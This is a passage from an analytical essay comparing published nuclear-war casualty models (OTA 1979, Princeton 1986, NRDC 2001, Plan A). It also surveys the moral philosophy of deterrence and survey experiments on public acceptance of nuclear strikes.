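The difficulty of calculation is a much better explanation for leaving out climate effects, and it still holds after more than 40 years of research. Palomar's consultants also considered whether planners needed to know about these effects. They wrote that if only a very large war could cause a nuclear winter, the immediate destruction would be so great that the later effects would have "relatively little consequence for planning purposes". That might be true for the two countries fighting, but it leaves out the people in other countries who would go hungry.

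A Pentagon advisory panel that Weinberger quoted thought the evidence allowed anything from no long-term effect on the climate to months of freezing temperatures. An official who leaves climate out of a casualty estimate is in practice assuming no effect, the lowest end of that range, and uncertainty does not make that the best estimate.

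## Casualty models built outside the war-planning staffs

Between 1979 and 2019, four groups outside the war-planning staffs published their own casualty estimates. They had to infer many of the targets because the war plan was secret, but their results depended at least as much on assumptions about shelter, fire and fallout, which anyone could examine.

### The Office of Technology Assessment's four attacks

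The Senate committee that had questioned Schlesinger asked OTA to put "abstract measures of strategic power into more comprehensible terms". OTA was only partly an outsider, since the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency helped with the study. Its advisory panel included both Drell and General Dougherty, the former head of Strategic Air Command. But OTA designed its own attacks, based on what it thought existing forces would do if ordered to hit those targets.

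The smallest attack modeled was on a single city, Detroit or Leningrad. It would kill between 220,000 and 2.5 million people, depending on the weapons and conditions.

OTA's next case used ten missiles against oil refineries. It imagined leaders who wanted to do as much damage as possible to energy production and did not care how many civilians died. The Soviet attack would destroy 64 percent of American refining capacity and kill about 5 million people. The American attack would destroy 73 percent of Soviet capacity but kill only about 1 million, because Soviet refineries tended to be farther from homes and most of the American missiles carried small warheads.

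The third case was a counterforce attack, which OTA thought might kill as many as 20 million people. In the fourth, each side used much of its arsenal against military and economic targets.

For these larger attacks, OTA published a summary of the government's own estimates as Appendix D, based on secret studies for the Pentagon, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence agencies. The table below combines the appendix's low and high ranges, shown as shares of each country's population killed.

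| Targets | Americans, not evacuated | Americans, evacuated | Soviet citizens, not evacuated | Soviet citizens, evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 1–10% | no estimate | up to 4% | no estimate |
| All nuclear forces | up to 11% | 5–7% | up to 5% | up to 2% |
| Nuclear forces and other military targets | 14–27% | 18–25% | 15–24% | 6–9% |
| Military and economic targets | 35–77% | 10–43% | 20–40% | 9–14% |

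In a population of about 220 million Americans, the range of 35 to 77 percent means 77 million to 169 million deaths. The appendix gave no "best estimate" because too many of the inputs were uncertain. It advised readers to compare the attacks with one another instead of relying on any single number, and warned that most of the unknowns would raise the death toll.

Much of the spread in the estimates came from assumptions about shelter. In the attack on all American nuclear forces, an estimated 7 percent of Americans would die with the civil defence that existed, fewer than 1 percent if everyone had a protection factor of at least 25, and 11 percent if everyone had a factor of only 3. An analyst could therefore raise the estimated toll from under 2 million to about 24 million by changing the assumed shelter and keeping the same aim points.

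Evacuation made the most difference to American deaths when the attack included economic targets. The lowest estimates, 10 to 26 percent of Americans killed, depended on the government moving out 80 percent of the people in risk areas and on everyone then having a protection factor of at least 25. If only a third to two-thirds of the people outside the cities found good shelter, 32 to 43 percent of Americans would die. FEMA's later claim that 80 percent would survive fits only the more favourable assumptions.

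The Soviet figures were lower partly because the analysts always had the Soviet Union strike first, with larger weapons. They also assumed that the war would end after one attack by each side, although a longer war was more likely, according to the appendix. They specified the damage to military and economic targets first, then calculated how many people would die as a result. The planners of SIOP-62 had set their priorities in the same order.

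### The Princeton calculations of 1986

Daugherty and colleagues simulated three attacks on the United States, each with about 100 one-megaton air bursts, to learn how much an attacker would spare civilians by choosing different targets. The first attack hit the centres of the 100 largest urban areas. The second hit 101 factories that a Pentagon contractor had ranked as the most important to military industry. The third hit 99 nuclear sites, including bomber bases, naval ports and command posts. The team found these sites in published books and directories.

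They calculated deaths using both the government's blast method and a fire method based on Postol's work. For the fire method, they assumed that everyone in the burning area would die, except in its outer 2 kilometres, where half would. They tried fire radii of 8, 12 and 15 kilometres.

Daugherty and colleagues estimated that the attack on city centres would kill 14 million people when deaths were calculated by the blast method, and between 23 million and 56 million by the fire method. Aiming at factories reduced the estimates only to 11 million for blast and 17 to 38 million for fire, because most of the factories were in large urban areas. For the attack on nuclear sites, the estimates were 3 million for blast and 6, 11 or 19 million for fire. The factory attack therefore kills more than 10 million people by either method, but the claim that even a "limited" attack on purely nuclear targets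 could do so depends on assuming that fires reach at least about 12 kilometres.

The 100 warheads were about 1 percent of the Soviet strategic arsenal. A missile defence that stopped 99 percent of a full attack could still let through enough weapons to kill tens of millions of people.

The physicists also simulated a full counterforce attack, with almost 3,000 warheads totaling 1,340 megatons aimed at 1,215 targets. They estimated 13 to 34 million deaths, and 25 to 64 million casualties in all. In 1975, the Pentagon had estimated 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths from a similar attack.

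The two teams got similar results when they used similar assumptions. For an attack on the silos alone, the Pentagon had estimated 5.6 million deaths, and the Princeton model gave 4.9 million with the same assumed sensitivity to radiation and later cancers excluded. This is good evidence that outsiders could reproduce an official calculation. The higher totals came from adding targets, such as command posts and weapon stores, and from less optimistic assumptions about the effects on people.

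The Princeton team tried lethal doses of 350 and 250 rads as well as the official 450 (for fallout, roughly the same as 450 rem), since survivors would be hungry, injured and without much medical care. The team assumed that half the population had shelter with a protection factor of 3 and half had a factor of 10. They pointed out that even a perfect shelter would have an effective factor of only about 20 for someone who went out for two hours a day after the first two days.

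They left out deaths from hunger, disease and economic collapse. They also left out the civilian airports to which bombers would disperse in a crisis. The Air Force had used 40 of these airports during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Many of the 40 were near large cities, so including them would have raised the toll considerably.

### The war plan reconstructed from public data

By 2001 outsiders could attempt something much closer to the war plan. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization, built a database of almost 7,000 possible targets in Russia. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes the method.

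Arms control had made much of the work possible. Under the START treaty, the two countries exchanged publicly available coordinates of missile silos, submarine bases and bomber bases. The analysts got the locations of army units west of the Urals from another treaty's data. They also used declassified spy-satellite photographs, commercial images, military maps and lists of radio transmitters. They knew less about leadership bunkers and important factories.

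They then had to guess which sites the planners would attack. They believed the main option against Russian nuclear forces, Major Attack Option 1, covered 1,000 to 1,200 targets and avoided cities as far as possible. Their version used up to 1,289 warheads, 720 of them against silos. Of 175 suitable command and communications sites, they included only the 97 with no more than 10,000 people living within 5 kilometres. This was a reasonable reading of the rule about avoiding cities, but the real planners may have read it less strictly, as Frank Miller found they had in the early 1980s.

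The attack would take 30 minutes and destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces. It would cause 11 to 17 million casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths. The range reflects the winds in different months, the share of each weapon's energy that came from fission, and whether people sheltered in houses or apartment blocks. The National Security Archive describes one of the group's fallout calculations in which nobody had any shelter and casualties reached 19.7 million, including 16 million deaths.

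McKinzie and his colleagues also modeled attacks on Russian cities, using either the 192 warheads on one submarine or 150 land-based missiles with one warhead each. For the missile attack, the estimated death toll depends heavily on the casualty model, even with the same weapons and aim points. It is 9.4 million if everyone is inside reinforced-concrete buildings, 31.5 million using OTA's blast method, and 56.2 million using Postol's fire method.

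McKinzie and colleagues revisited McNamara's criterion by counting everyone who lived within the fire radius of each explosion, which they took as 9 kilometres. They calculated that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons could threaten a quarter of Russia's population, compared with the about 280 one-megaton warheads implied by McNamara's 1964 estimates. Their calculation shows how many people a small force could endanger, but a planner who wanted to be sure of killing them would need more weapons to allow for misses and failures.

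### Plan A

The other three studies had described attacks but included little about how the war began. Alexander Glaser, Alex Wellerstein and their colleagues wanted to show how a conventional war could become a nuclear one. They began *Plan A*, a project of Princeton's Science and Global Security group, for an exhibition in 2017 and released it as a four-minute video in 2019.

*How a Nuclear War Could Unfold* (Glaser 2022) describes a scenario in which Russia fires a nuclear warning shot to halt a NATO advance and NATO answers with one weapon. Russia then sends 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops, and NATO replies with about 180. This phase causes 2.6 million casualties. NATO then launches 600 warheads at Russian nuclear forces, and Russia fires its missiles before they can be destroyed, causing another 3.4 million casualties. Finally, each side fires 5 to 10 warheads at each of the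 other's 30 largest cities and economic centres. This phase takes 45 minutes and causes 85.3 million casualties.

The published total is 91.5 million casualties, made up of 34.1 million deaths and 57.4 million injuries. The three phases add up to 91.3 million, and rounding cannot fully explain the difference. Readers have sometimes mistaken casualties for deaths. For example, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that the exchange of battlefield weapons would kill 2.6 million people, but that figure includes injuries.

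The group chose targets from its own assessments of both countries' forces and plans, and took its casualty figures from NUKEMAP, Wellerstein's online calculator of nuclear effects. It counted only immediate deaths and injuries. The Arms Control Association notes that fallout, the collapse of medical care and a possible nuclear winter would add many more deaths.

Leaving out fallout matters most in the counterforce phase. In the same presentation, Glaser showed an NRDC map of an attack on the missile field at Kozelsk, about 150 miles from Moscow, and said the attack would kill several million people in the region. By that estimate, fallout from an attack on one missile field could do as much harm as the entire exchange against nuclear forces does in the simulation. Glaser did not present *Plan A* as a forecast or as the most likely course of a war.

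### Why the totals differ

The table compares the main results. The percentages from Appendix D are converted into deaths using a population of 220 million.

| Model | Attack | Deaths (millions) | Casualties (millions) | Local fallout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1979 | Ten missiles on US oil refineries | about 5 | no estimate | Yes |
| Government studies in Appendix D | US nuclear forces, no evacuation | up to 24 | about twice the deaths | Yes |
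| Government studies in Appendix D | US military and economic targets, no evacuation | 77–169 | no total | Yes |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | About 100 warheads on US nuclear sites | 3–19 | 10–21 | No |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | 100 warheads on US city centres | 14–56 | 32–61 | No |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | Almost 3,000 warheads on US nuclear forces | 13–34 | 25–64 | Yes |
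| McKinzie and colleagues, 2001 | About 1,300 warheads on Russian nuclear forces | 8–12 | 11–17 | Yes |
| McKinzie and colleagues, 2001 | 150 warheads on Russian cities, air bursts | 9–56 | 14–56 | No |
| *Plan A*, 2019 | War between NATO and Russia, ending with attacks on cities | 34 | 91.5 | No |

The two large counterforce attacks differ partly because the weapons had become smaller. The 1986 attack totaled 1,340 megatons, while NRDC's *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces* gives 295 to 321 megatons for the 2001 attack. Lower yield produces less fallout, but the attacks also hit different countries with different winds and populations.

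The share of casualties who die depends on whether a model calculates them from blast or from fire. In the Princeton attack on city centres, 44 percent of casualties die under the blast method and 82 percent with the middle fire radius. In *Plan A* the share is 37 percent, with 57.4 million people counted as injured. If mass fires spread through the cities as Postol expected, many of those injured people would die.

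The table therefore does not show whether nuclear war became more or less deadly. *Plan A* estimates 34 million deaths, compared with 169 million at the top of Appendix D, but the government analysts modelled attacks with thousands of weapons, counted fallout and, in their worst case, assumed no civil defence.

### Whether the models changed policy

There is no clear evidence that any of the four changed a war plan or the size of a nuclear force. OTA had warned that evacuation might not work even if the government planned for it, yet the Reagan administration backed crisis relocation three years later. OTA's study may have strengthened opposition to the programme, but the doctors and many others also strengthened it.

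The Princeton physicists hoped their results would make leaders less eager for counterforce weapons. President Clinton's 1997 guidance dropped the aim of prevailing in a long nuclear war but kept the options for striking Russia's nuclear forces and leaders.

NRDC (2001) called on the new Bush administration to abolish the SIOP. Later that year the administration's Nuclear Posture Review, in a summary reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, conceded that nuclear planning had undergone "only modest revision" since the Soviet Union collapsed, and promised to change how it was done. NRDC's report was probably not the reason, because George W. Bush had promised large cuts in May 2000, a year before it appeared, and his officials were already reviewing nuclear policy when it did.

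*Plan A* reached a much larger audience, with more than 3.2 million views by April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made its opening seem more plausible. It may have affected how the public thinks about escalation, but that is different from changing government plans.

### What is public now

Almost all official American estimates from the 1980s onwards remain secret, and the outline for Reagan's 1982 briefing is a rare exception. In 1995 Congress closed OTA, which had published the executive branch's ranges. According to McKinzie and colleagues, when senators asked in 2000 how many civilians an American attack on Russia would kill, the officials in charge of the SIOP refused to answer, even in closed session. They probably had a figure, because planners analyzed each option's consequences and estimated the deaths.

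The newest attempt at a public assessment is an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the United Nations General Assembly voted to create on 24 December 2024. Only Britain, France and Russia opposed the proposal when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on it that November.

*Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the panel's mandate. The 21 members serve as individual experts, not government representatives. They are to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war from the first days to several decades later, including its effects on climate, farming, public health and the world economy. They are also to study fallout, which the National Academies had been told to exclude. The panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, addressed the disarmament committee on 21 October 2025, and the panel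 is due to submit its report in 2027. It can take evidence from governments but cannot make the nuclear states disclose their own estimates.

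## Moral objections to calculating acceptable mass death

Better data could not have answered the moral objections to casualty planning. Critics often conflate three of them. The first is that a government may never kill innocent people as a means, however many lives this saves. The second is that it may cause civilian deaths only as a side effect, and only in proportion to what it gains. The third is that sincerely threatening mass murder is wrong even if the threat works. Other philosophers thought governments had a duty to compare casualty estimates, but disagreed about which policy the estimates supported.

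### Killing the innocent as a means

In 1956 the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed her university's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956), she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are neither fighting nor supplying fighters with the means to fight, whether or not they are blameless. Soldiers may therefore attack a conscript who had no choice about serving, but not a farmer whose wheat feeds the enemy's army.

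Anscombe accepted that, in the circumstances, the bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, but she argued that the Allies had created those circumstances by insisting on unconditional surrender and disregarding Japan's attempts to negotiate. This argument holds only if there was a better alternative, but her principle would forbid the bombing even if the only alternative had been a bloodier invasion.

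If Anscombe is right, McNamara's assured-destruction criterion was a plan for murder, and lowering the required share of the Soviet population from 30 percent to 20 did not change that. On her view, planners also could not defend the plan by saying that they were aiming at the ministries and factories inside a city. She held that attackers who can hit a target only by attacking an area full of innocent people cannot claim that those people died by accident.

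Anscombe's principle does not forbid casualty estimates. In *War and Murder* (Anscombe, 1961), she wrote that weighing consequences often helps determine what is just, as long as nobody breaks an absolute prohibition to get a better result. This view allows Kahn's estimates of how many Americans fallout shelters would save, although Newman had attacked the whole idea of planning for nuclear war.

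Anscombe also tried to explain how people had come to accept massacres. She blamed pacifism, which taught that all killing in war is wicked. She argued that people who believed this but thought some wars had to be fought concluded that they would do evil anyway, and stopped setting limits. Her evidence was mostly arguments she had heard people make, so it does not show how common this reasoning was.

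John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez applied the same prohibition to deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that Western deterrence rested on a real intention to kill Soviet civilians, so the United States and its allies had to give up deterrence even if the Soviet Union kept its weapons and came to dominate them. They also argued that no calculation could show which outcome was worse, because mass death and the loss of political freedom have no common measure.

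Many opponents of this view accept the prohibition in ordinary cases but not when obeying it would allow a catastrophe. According to Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), several philosophers who describe such rules as absolute concede that this exception might be necessary. But applying the exception again requires counting deaths, since someone must decide how many make a catastrophe. At most, the exception could excuse threatening nuclear retaliation, because a government that retaliates against an all-out attack can no longer prevent the catastrophe that was supposed to justify the killing.

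### Deaths foreseen but not intended

A ban on killing the innocent would rule out almost any war if it covered every civilian death an attacker could foresee. The doctrine of double effect avoids this by distinguishing the deaths a person intends from those they only foresee. Anscombe gave the example of a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with a drug that may also kill the patient. Under the doctrine, soldiers may bomb a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die, provided those deaths are neither their aim nor their means. The deaths must also be proportionate to the military gain.

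Anscombe thought that Catholics had often abused the doctrine of double effect. A bomber who destroys a city cannot make this lawful by telling himself that he intends only to end the war, because he also intends the means he has chosen. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, challenges even her claim that the bomber of a munitions factory merely foresees the civilian deaths.

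Planners who rely on double effect need complete casualty estimates. Anscombe warned that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" turns a permissible attack into murder. The American planners who left fire out of their estimates therefore had weak grounds for claiming that the deaths were proportionate. Planners who rely on double effect would also have to count people outside the enemy country. Gerald Dworkin points out in *Nuclear Intentions* that foreigners harmed by fallout or nuclear winter are noncombatants even if every citizen of an aggressor nation shares responsibility for its actions. The allied and neutral deaths in the estimate that Ellsberg remembered would therefore count.

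#### Ramsey and Walzer on counterforce

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, argued in the 1960s that the United States could have a just deterrent if it aimed only at military forces. Such attacks would still kill many civilians, and Soviet leaders would fear those deaths even though the United States did not intend them. They could also never be sure that the United States would not turn the same weapons on their cities.

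Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Ramsey was relying on the deaths he called unintended. If someone invented a warhead that destroyed a missile silo and harmed nobody outside it, a commander who wanted only to destroy the silo would gladly use it. But on Ramsey's account, replacing the old warheads would remove part of what deterred the Soviet Union. Walzer's criticism is convincing about Ramsey's strategy of deterrence, but it does not show that every strike on a silo intends to kill civilians. Walzer thought deterrence was a bad way of coping with a permanent emergency, but he did not call for immediate disarmament and thought there might be no practical alternative to deterrence.

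Some nuclear attacks might pass both tests. Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* considers limited strikes on remote military installations, which might not be intended to kill noncombatants and might be proportionate if they led to a favourable settlement. A large attack, such as the one on Russia's nuclear forces that McKinzie and his colleagues modelled, is much harder to defend because it would kill millions. A defender would have to claim that the attack prevented something worse, such as a Russian launch, and would not provoke one. The requirement of proportionality does not specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable for each missile destroyed, so two planners could apply it honestly and reach limits that differ by millions of deaths.

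#### The bishops' letter

In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the American National Conference of Catholic Bishops condemned any use of nuclear weapons to destroy population centres, and any retaliation that would kill many innocent people indiscriminately and disproportionately. The bishops could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, however small. They were "highly skeptical" that such a war could stay limited, and put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed it could.

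Greater accuracy did not remove their doubts. In a passage quoted by the Catholic Review, they warned that accurate weapons could make escalation more likely, and that many "discriminating" weapons could together kill very large numbers of civilians. This directly challenged Schlesinger's case for limited options because they applied the test to the whole war that might follow, not just the first attack. A defender of those options could answer that leaders with only large attacks available might use them.

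### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny opposed both retaliating against cities and sincerely threatening to do so, even though the threat might prevent a war. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (Kenny, 1985), he saw little moral difference between the country that attacks first and the one that strikes back. He also thought it was wrong to form the intention to retaliate.

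Kavka calls the rule behind this view the Wrongful Intentions Principle, meaning that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. The rule seems to cover conditional intentions too. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, he is at fault even if the neighbour never does.

Kavka nevertheless argued that the principle fails for some deterrent threats. His argument has four steps:

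1. A country can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because the enemy would probably discover a bluff.
2. The intention will very probably work, so the country will probably never have to carry it out.
3. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and would be wrong.
4. Enough lives are at stake that the country should form the intention, although it should not act on it.

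The argument depends on an intention having effects separate from those of the intended act. David Gauthier, another philosopher, thought that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was also rational to retaliate. Kavka answered with an example in which someone offers a person a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, for intending at midnight tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make the person very sick for a day. By the afternoon the person already has the money and no longer has a reason to drink, so a good reason to form an intention need not be a good reason to carry it out.

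James Sterba, who shared Kenny's view, compared deterrence to armed robbery, where a sincere threat is wrong even though it usually gets the robber the money without a shot. Kavka replied that the robber is not preventing a grave injustice. That difference is real, but the comparison also makes deterrence look better in one respect, because the robber threatens the person whose behaviour he wants to change, while a threat against cities puts civilians at risk to influence their government.

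Dworkin made a similar point with two imaginary missile defences. One sends half of all incoming missiles back to where they were launched, and the other sends them to enemy cities. Dworkin would permit only the first, because the second endangers civilians as a means of deterrence. This would hold even if the launch sites were so close to cities that just as many civilians would die. Kavka thought the choice might reveal something about the defenders' values, but that both devices could be permissible if the danger was small and the benefit large enough.

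#### Could a government avoid the intention?

A government that accepted Kenny's conclusion could not solve the problem just by rewriting its declared policy. Kavka considered two ways of keeping a deterrent without intending mass murder. Leaders could wait until an attack came to decide whether to retaliate, or plan to retaliate only against military and economic targets far from cities.

Leaders who postponed the decision would still need weapons and plans ready for use, so the staff in Omaha might make much the same casualty estimates. If leaders promised to strike only remote targets, the enemy could move valuable assets into cities. If they adopted this limit in secret, missile crews and ordinary citizens would still support what they believed was a threat to destroy cities. Kavka also feared that either policy would be less reliable at deterring a future leader who was willing to take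 large risks. War would then be more likely, which would put enemy civilians in more danger too.

In a statement quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the Catholic bishops condemned the declared intent to use strategic nuclear weapons but said they would tolerate possession as the lesser evil while disarmament negotiations made progress. Their later 1983 letter gave deterrence a "strictly conditional moral acceptance".

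Kavka charged that the bishops appeared to contradict themselves by condemning nuclear use, approving of deterrence and believing it wrong to intend a wrongful act. The bishops could answer that they had accepted only deterrence without the intention to use nuclear weapons indiscriminately or disproportionately, which their letter forbids. But then their acceptance did not cover the American war plan, which included major attacks on industry in and around cities. Ten years later, in the USCCB's *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace*, the bishops reported that some people wanted to withdraw even conditional acceptance, because the Soviet threat had ended and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to eliminate their weapons.

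Kavka argued that a rational and morally good person could not simply decide to intend a massacre. Such a person would first have to become worse, perhaps through re-education, until they were willing to carry it out. He thought this deliberate self-corruption could be right if it prevented a disaster. If so, a government that needs its threats to be sincere has a reason to make its officials less troubled by mass death. Kavka offered no evidence that any government had done this.

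### Comparing expected deaths

The philosopher Douglas Lackey opposed deterrence on grounds that Anscombe would have rejected. In 1982 he compared it with unilateral nuclear disarmament by the likely consequences for everyone. He feared a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons under deterrence, and an attack by the Soviet Union alone under disarmament. As Lackey recalls in *Immoral Risks*, deterrence was preferable only if it made a two-sided war more than 15 times less likely than a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. He did not believe the difference was that large, so he concluded that deterrence failed even by the kind of reasoning its defenders used.

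An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the probabilities. Suppose a two-sided war would kill 300 million people and a one-sided attack 20 million, a ratio of 15 to 1. If the chance of an attack after disarmament is 10 percent, the expected death toll under disarmament is 2 million. In the table, only the chance of war under deterrence changes.

| Chance of a two-sided war under deterrence | Expected deaths under deterrence | Expected deaths under disarmament | Policy with fewer expected deaths |
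|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 million | 2 million | Disarmament |
| 1% | 3 million | 2 million | Disarmament |
| 0.5% | 1.5 million | 2 million | Deterrence |

The ranking reverses at about 0.67 percent. Nobody could have told a 1 percent chance of war from a 0.5 percent chance, since no two-sided nuclear war had ever happened. Officials calculated casualties on the assumption that a war had started, so their estimates did not measure how likely one was.

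The ranking also depends on whose deaths count. In *War and Peace*, McMahan writes that policy-makers normally judge options only by how they affect the national interest. Suppose Americans would be half the dead in a two-sided war and all the dead in a one-sided attack. With a 1 percent chance of war, deterrence would lead to an expected 1.5 million American deaths and disarmament to 2 million. A planner who counts only Americans would choose deterrence, while one who counts everyone would choose disarmament.

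The climate effects matter even more. If a two-sided war caused the 5 billion famine deaths that Xia and Robock's group projected, and a one-sided attack killed 20 million people, deterrence would result in fewer expected deaths only if the chance of war were below 0.04 percent.

Lackey later complained that defenders of deterrence had no rational grounds for thinking war was as unlikely as they claimed. The criticism was fair, but his own conclusion also rested on a judgement about probabilities that nobody had measured. His case was easier to make because he needed only to doubt a fifteenfold difference.

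#### Kavka's rule for avoiding disaster

In 1980 Kavka argued that expected value was the wrong method when the probabilities were so unreliable. He described the choice as one between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination by the rival superpower, which would be a lesser disaster. He also rejected the maximin rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would favour disarmament however unlikely nuclear war became.

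Kavka proposed choosing the policy with the lower chance of any disaster. Planners would then need to know only which disaster was more likely, not by how much. He judged that domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, and concluded that deterrence was permissible.

If one treats a Soviet attack as the disaster to be feared after disarmament, Kavka's rule favors deterrence in every row of the table, even the first, where deterrence has three times as many expected deaths. The rule is therefore reasonable only when the disasters are similar in size. Someone who values political freedom very highly might see nuclear war and Soviet domination that way, but this is much less plausible if a war could starve most of the world.

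McMahan (1986) set out an argument for disarmament that gives more weight to the worst outcome. Under this principle, a government should reduce the chance of a very bad outcome even if this makes a much less bad one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction. In the table's first row, disarmament removes a 2 percent chance of a two-sided war but adds a 10 percent chance of an attack. That increase is too large for the principle to support disarmament. Planners would still need rough probabilities to apply the principle.

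#### Nye's conditions

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear proliferation in the Carter administration, looked for a position between absolute rules and a single calculation. He developed it in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) and returned to it in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* He starts from what he calls the usability paradox, that nuclear weapons must be usable enough to deter but not so easy to use that war becomes more likely. He therefore accepts deterrence only if it serves a just and proportionate cause, limits the means used and prudently considers all the consequences.

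Nye derived five maxims from these conditions. Governments should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal, minimize harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of war in the near term, and rely less on nuclear weapons over time. A planner can follow much of this advice without estimating the probability of war. An absolutist like Anscombe would object that minimizing harm to the innocent differs from refusing to murder them, and Lackey could object that the maxims do not settle whether to keep the weapons.

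The maxims can also conflict. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Scott Sagan describes newer American weapons that would kill fewer civilians near a target because they are far more accurate than early submarine missiles and can explode with much lower yields. He wants strategists to debate whether such weapons strengthen deterrence by making threats to use them more credible. They might also make a president more willing to order a nuclear attack. Like Kahn's shelters, they could then raise expected deaths even if they reduced the deaths in any one war.

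## Whether casualty figures made nuclear war plans easier to accept

Casualty estimates might have unintentionally made officials less troubled by mass death, which Kavka thought a government could have reason to do deliberately. The claim that the estimates normalized nuclear war means that they made the officials who worked with them more willing to approve, keep or carry out a war plan than they would otherwise have been.

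The history of the plans cannot show whether casualty figures made them easier to accept. Officials calculated enormous death tolls and approved the plans anyway, but they might have approved them without any figures, because they feared the Soviet Union or wanted larger forces.

A number could make mass death easier to accept in at least four ways:

- A terrible figure can look moderate beside a worse one, as half a million deaths did when Kaysen compared his smaller strike with SIOP-62.
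- Meeting a target can replace asking whether to act, as when planners assigned weapons until they reached the required probability of damage.
- Deaths that nobody counts can drop out of the decision, as deaths from fire did.
- Secrecy and the division of labour can leave nobody responsible for the total, as in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs predicted that the United States would prevail without having seen the latest estimate of American losses.

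These cases fit the claim but do not prove it. Better evidence comes from experiments that change a number and record what people choose, and from people who lived among the strategists.

### Sagan and Valentino's survey

Sagan and another political scientist, Benjamin Valentino, tested whether Americans would accept the choice Truman made in 1945. As they recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, they asked a representative sample in 2015 about an imaginary war with Iran. In the scenario, continuing a ground invasion would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill about 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six percent of respondents preferred the strike.

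Other respondents read that the strike would kill 2 million civilians. In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that about 60 percent of the public had supported killing 100,000 and almost 60 percent had approved of killing 2 million, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares are slightly higher than 56 percent, probably because people can approve of a strike they would not have chosen themselves. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) concluded that most Americans put protecting their troops and winning the war first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians.

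Changing the weapon or the alternatives had a clearer effect. When the strike killed the same 100,000 people with conventional weapons, 67 percent preferred it to the invasion, 11 points more than preferred the nuclear strike. This suggests that some people objected to nuclear weapons in particular. According to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, support for the nuclear strike fell to 40.3 percent when respondents could also choose a diplomatic settlement, which 41.1 percent did. Many of those who preferred the strike to an invasion may mainly have wanted the war to end.

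Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged the survey in 2020. They repeated the question about conventional bombing, added questions about law and ethics, and found that most Americans believed targeting civilians was wrong. They argued that the answers depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

### Two million deaths beside 100,000

The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows, which he calls psychic numbing. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with Sagan and Valentino's scenario. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024, with equal numbers of men and women and roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The respondents were paid volunteers, not a representative sample.

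Each respondent read a mock news story, reproduced in the study's supplement, in which Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors. The United States would eventually win the ground war, but a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad would end it sooner. The researchers varied how many American soldiers would die without the strike and how many Iranian civilians the strike would kill. The table shows the share of respondents who preferred the strike.

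| American deaths if the ground war continued | Strike killing 100,000 | Strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

When 1,000 or fewer American lives were at stake, support was almost the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. At 20,000, the number Sagan and Valentino had used, support was 10 points lower for the strike that would kill 2 million, so respondents were not completely numb to the Iranian deaths. Some explained that they had compared the two tolls, and that 40,000 soldiers seemed like a lot relative to 100,000 civilians but very few relative to 2 million.

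The experiment tested numbing more directly with two further groups, for whom the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. As Slovic's theory predicts, support was lower than for a strike that reduced deaths from 8,000 to none, even though both would save 8,000 soldiers. But people may also have found the strike less useful because 12,000 soldiers would still die, regardless of any numbing.

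In the version in the top row of the table, participants read that continuing the war would bring political opposition, but they saw no estimate of American deaths. Support for either strike was about 7 points lower than in the version with 100 predicted deaths. The researchers ran this version a month later, so the comparison is not perfect, but it suggests that people give less weight to deaths they aren't told about. Here the omission made a nuclear strike less attractive because the missing deaths were the ones it would prevent. Leaving deaths from fire out of a war plan would have the opposite effect.

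Slovic and his colleagues then offered everyone the same three options: the ground war, the strike killing 100,000 and the strike killing 2 million.

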